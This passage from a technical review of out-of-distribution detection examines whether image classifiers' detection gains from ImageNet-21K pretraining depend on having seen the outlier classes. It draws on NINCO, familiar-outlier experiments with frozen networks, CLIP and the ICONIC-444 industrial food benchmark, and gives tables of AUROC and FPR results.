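| Mahalanobis | 61.6 / 39.2 | 67.5 / 53.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 55.9 / 41.6 | 59.9 / 46.1 |
| Best score for each network | 54.5 / 33.6 | 59.1 / 39.4 |

With MSP, pretraining lowered FPR95 by 15 points on the classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and only 8 on the others, as expected if pretraining helps by covering the outlier classes. With Mahalanobis, the reduction was smaller on the overlapping classes, at 14 points compared with 22 on the others. With relative Mahalanobis, or with the best score for each network, the two reductions were within about a point of each other. So most of the benefit on NINCO does not seem to depend on ImageNet-21K having a class for the outlier.

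The ViT-B is a partial exception, which matters because Fort and colleagues got their 96% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 with similar networks. With the Mahalanobis score, pretraining lowered the ViT-B's FPR95 from 60.6% to 26.8% on the overlapping classes and from 56.6% to 31.7% on the other nine. The reduction is about nine points larger on the overlapping classes, which may be because the model saw them in pretraining. But most of the improvement also appears on the classes without overlap.

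Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups, the overlapping classes and the nine others, differ in size and difficulty. Replacing one of the nine classes could move their average by up to 11 points. Which group is harder depends on the detection score. With MSP, 25 of the 26 trained networks did better on the overlapping classes, but with Mahalanobis, 23 of the 26 did better on the nine others. Most networks trained only on ImageNet-1K show the same two patterns, so exposure to ImageNet-21K cannot be the main cause.

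This also complicates the paper's statement that most models and methods do better on the overlapping classes, which is true of MSP but not of Mahalanobis. The paper also calls the ViT with Mahalanobis the best detector in both groups. It is the best on the 55 overlapping classes, but on the other nine its 31.7% is worse than the 27.5% of a pretrained ConvNeXt-B with ViM.

A class missing from ImageNet-21K's list can still appear in its images, for example in the background or under a broader label. Pretraining covered the nine classes less than the 55, but it may still have included images of them.

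### Familiar outliers and frozen networks

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, asked whether pretraining on the outlier classes helps detection at all. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a linear classifier for the ID classes. For familiar outliers, they used ImageNet-30 and ImageNet-20-O, two small sets of ImageNet-1K classes, and removed classes that overlapped with the ID set. The images came from ImageNet's validation and test data, so the networks had trained on the same classes but not the same photographs.

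Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet's labels, and others from the images alone, using self-supervised methods (BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO). The table gives the results with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and MSP as the score.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-20-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.77 | 73.88 | 79.98 | 81.42 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 76.54 | 72.87 | 72.50 | 76.72 |
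| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 76.33 | 73.28 | 71.67 | 71.72 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 71.91 | 69.22 | 49.23 | 53.85 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.73 | 75.68 | 89.54 | 90.78 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 78.45 | 74.42 | 55.51 | 62.42 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 76.49 | 73.29 | 56.62 | 63.97 |

The kind of pretraining mattered little on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on the ImageNet outliers. The ViT-S pretrained with labels reached about 90%, while the two pretrained without labels did little better than chance on ImageNet-30, even though they classified CIFAR-100 more accurately.

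Miyai and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar because its images are blurry, even though ImageNet covers some of its classes. Their comparison therefore doesn't separate familiar content from familiar style. To do that, they also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on iNaturalist plants and SUN scenes, which are sharp photographs like ImageNet's but are meant to exclude ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 pretrained with labels reached 95.77% on ImageNet-30, 87.31% on iNaturalist and 89.85% on SUN. With SwAV pretraining, the figures were 81.05%, 87.45% and 88.69%.

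The network pretrained with labels did six to eight points better on classes in its pretraining data, while the SwAV network did six to eight points worse. The three outlier sets differ in other ways, but this result supports the overlap objection for networks pretrained with labels, such as the ImageNet-21K ViTs. For self-supervised networks, pretraining on similar images may even hurt detection.

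Miyai and colleagues suggest that training with labels pulls the images of each class into a compact cluster, and that the cluster of an unseen class tends to stay outside the regions of the ID classes. Without labels, the images of a class are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. Suppose there are two ID classes, and on a typical ID image one logit exceeds the other by about 4, which gives a top probability of 0.98. If the gap is below 0.5 for every image of an outlier class, their top probabilities stay below 0.63 and MSP detects them. If the gap varies from 0 to 5, some of the top probabilities exceed 0.99, and MSP misses those images.

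However, a compact cluster can also fall entirely inside an ID class, and the detector then accepts nearly every image in the cluster. Something like this may have happened with the fur seals. Miyai and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a sketch of the decision boundaries rather than a measurement of where the clusters lie, so it remains a hypothesis.

CLIP did poorly in the same kind of test. Miyai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, without using class names. With a ViT-B/16 and CIFAR-100 as the ID set, CLIP's accuracy was 82.39%, slightly higher than the 80.32% of a network pretrained with ImageNet labels. But its AUROC on ImageNet-30 was only 68.04%, compared with 93.42% for the ImageNet-pretrained network. CLIP's training data probably included many images of these objects, but this did not help a detector that used only the probabilities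 of the ID classes.

The embeddings still contained the information needed to detect out-of-distribution images. When Miyai and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score directly to the embeddings, CLIP's AUROC on the same test rose from 68.04% to 99.97%. MoCo v2, which had done no better than chance with MSP, reached 100%.

Image quality probably explains much of these near-perfect results, because the ID images were enlarged from 32 pixels and the outliers were sharp. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, where both datasets are blurry, the nearest-neighbour score did worse than MSP, at 81.55% against 88.31% for the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels. When the ID set was Caltech-101, which contains ordinary photographs of objects, the nearest-neighbour score still raised MoCo v2's result on ImageNet-20-O from 85.36% to 96.36%, but the network pretrained with labels gained only 0.4 points.

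Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the difference in detection performance between the kinds of pretraining. On CIFAR-10 vs ImageNet-30 with MSP, fine-tuning raised ViT-S from 98.16% to 99.43% after pretraining with labels, and from 80.00% to 99.13% after DINO. Miyai and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the network forgetting what it had learned about the ImageNet classes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, since detection improved for every network they fine-tuned. Fine-tuning may instead have made the ID classes more compact, so that fewer outliers fell among them.

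### Industrial images far from any pretraining set

Another approach is to use images that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. ICONIC-444 contains 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and beans. Krumpl and colleagues photographed the items in free fall inside a prototype sorting machine, against a plain blue background. The labels are also unusually clean, since people who had not worked on the collection inspected 63,936 of the images and found 25 that contained something unexpected.

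The benchmark has four in-distribution tasks: seven almond classes, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 undamaged foods. The near outliers are food classes outside the task, and the far outliers are non-food items such as glass and stones. The extreme outliers are photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and a texture dataset, and the synthetic outliers include noise, plain colours and simple shapes.

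Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 post-hoc scores on a ResNet-18 and a small transformer, both trained from scratch, so earlier exposure to the unseen classes could not help. The table gives some of their near-OOD results, averaged over both networks and all four tasks. They added FPR99, the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 99% of ID images, because a food producer can rarely afford to throw away 5% of its good products.

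| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 88.13 | 35.74 | 54.59 |
| ViM | 85.53 | 45.37 | 66.79 |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.32 | 43.75 | 65.54 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.96 | 45.27 | 64.29 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.33 | 48.23 | 68.30 |
| MSP | 79.90 | 68.81 | 87.78 |
| Energy | 77.59 | 59.77 | 78.72 |

The classifiers were 93% to 96% accurate, but even the best detector, the Gram-matrix method, accepted more than a third of the near outliers. The same method had been the worst in Winkens and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Texture is probably a much better guide in close-up images of food than in tiny photographs of vehicles. But the method also failed in less subtle cases, accepting 93.4% of rye flakes and 90.6% of wood pellets on the almond task with the ResNet-18.

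Krumpl and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt-P, a small convolutional network, on the almond task with and without ImageNet-1K pretraining. This comparison comes closest to showing what pretraining contributes when it has not covered the near outliers. The table gives AUROC without pretraining, then with it. SCALE is a post-hoc method that rescales the network's activations.

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
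|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 91.42 / 93.57 | 94.75 / 94.08 | 99.99 / 99.90 | 99.95 / 99.57 |
| ViM | 62.21 / 93.17 | 61.77 / 94.20 | 97.83 / 99.74 | 88.08 / 98.50 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.77 / 90.60 | 88.29 / 92.93 | 91.76 / 97.42 | 89.08 / 96.36 |
| SCALE | 69.35 / 82.53 | 70.88 / 84.24 | 50.24 / 93.87 | 59.97 / 91.22 |
| MSP | 73.14 / 87.71 | 74.64 / 89.42 | 57.50 / 93.92 | 61.05 / 93.87 |

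Pretraining raised near-OOD detection by 14.6 points with MSP and by 31 points with ViM. Familiarity with the outliers is unlikely to explain gains this large, because ImageNet contains no pictures from a sorting machine. Familiarity may still have contributed a little, since ImageNet includes pictures of some foods.

The results on extreme and synthetic outliers also suggest that having seen similar images in pretraining is not the main reason for the improvement. MSP gained 36 points on the extreme outliers, some of which come from ImageNet, and almost as much, 33 points, on the synthetic ones (noise, plain colours and shapes), which were not part of pretraining.

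Pretraining hardly mattered, though, with the best score, Gram matrices. It added only 2.2 points on near outliers, and FPR95 rose slightly, from 34.99% to 36.73%. With the best listed score for each version, pretraining lowered FPR95 from 34.99% to 30.70%, a much smaller improvement than on NINCO. The almond task also has only about 9,400 training images, which puts a network trained from scratch at a disadvantage that might shrink on a larger task.

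Larger networks and broader pretraining did not reliably improve detection. ConvNeXt-T, pretrained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes, had the best near-OOD result on the almond task, with an AUROC of 94.65% and an FPR95 of 23.40% using ViM. ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, reached an AUROC of 92.77% with Gram matrices, slightly less than the much smaller ConvNeXt-P. The comparison omits the Mahalanobis score, which worked best for the pretrained ViT-B on NINCO. Krumpl and colleagues also tested CLIP and report no clear advantage over the simpler networks, particularly on near and far outliers.

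The rare skin conditions in Roy and colleagues' dermatology study are also outliers that general photograph collections probably cover poorly. But the researchers compared only pretrained networks, so their study cannot show how much pretraining contributed.

### Which results the overlap affects

Prior exposure is an advantage for many deployed systems. The unknown objects that a system encounters when sorting holiday photographs or monitoring a road will usually be common ones, which a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K may well have learned to recognise. For such uses, exposure is no reason to discount the 96.23% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 or the high scores on SSB-hard, because the developer will use the same kind of backbone and benefit from similar exposure.

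The same figures are much weaker evidence about detecting objects that no large collection contains, such as a new product, an unfamiliar contaminant or a rare disease. The CIFAR results are the most doubtful evidence for such cases, because ImageNet-21K covers most of the outlier classes and training on its labels teaches the network to tell them apart. The few-shot results above 98% are equally doubtful because they used the same backbone. Every outlier class in SSB-hard overlaps with ImageNet-21K, so there is no unfamiliar group to compare.

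CLIP detects outliers better when it is given the actual names of the outlier classes. This method relies by design on pretraining having covered those classes, since a name helps only if CLIP has learned what it refers to.

NINCO's averages also mostly reflect classes that pretraining had covered, but pretraining helped about as much on the nine classes it had not covered. Together with the ICONIC-444 results, this is fairly good evidence that pretraining provides generally useful features as well as knowledge of particular classes. It is less certain how much pretraining improves on the best available score, since the gain on the almond task was small.

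Networks trained from scratch avoid the problem of pretraining on the unseen classes. These include the networks in the 2018 outlier-exposure experiments and most of those in OpenOOD v1.5. For pretrained networks, comparisons between scoring methods on the same network are safer than the methods' absolute results, but pretraining can still affect them. In Miyai and colleagues' tests, the nearest-neighbour score did far better than MSP on ImageNet outliers but worse than MSP on CIFAR-100.

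A more direct test would be to pretrain the same ViT on ImageNet-21K without any classes related to CIFAR-10, then fine-tune it on CIFAR-100. A second ViT would need the same training, but with an equal number of unrelated classes removed instead, to separate the effect of exposure from that of having less data. The difference between their scores on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 would show how much of the 96.23% came from pretraining on classes related to CIFAR-10.
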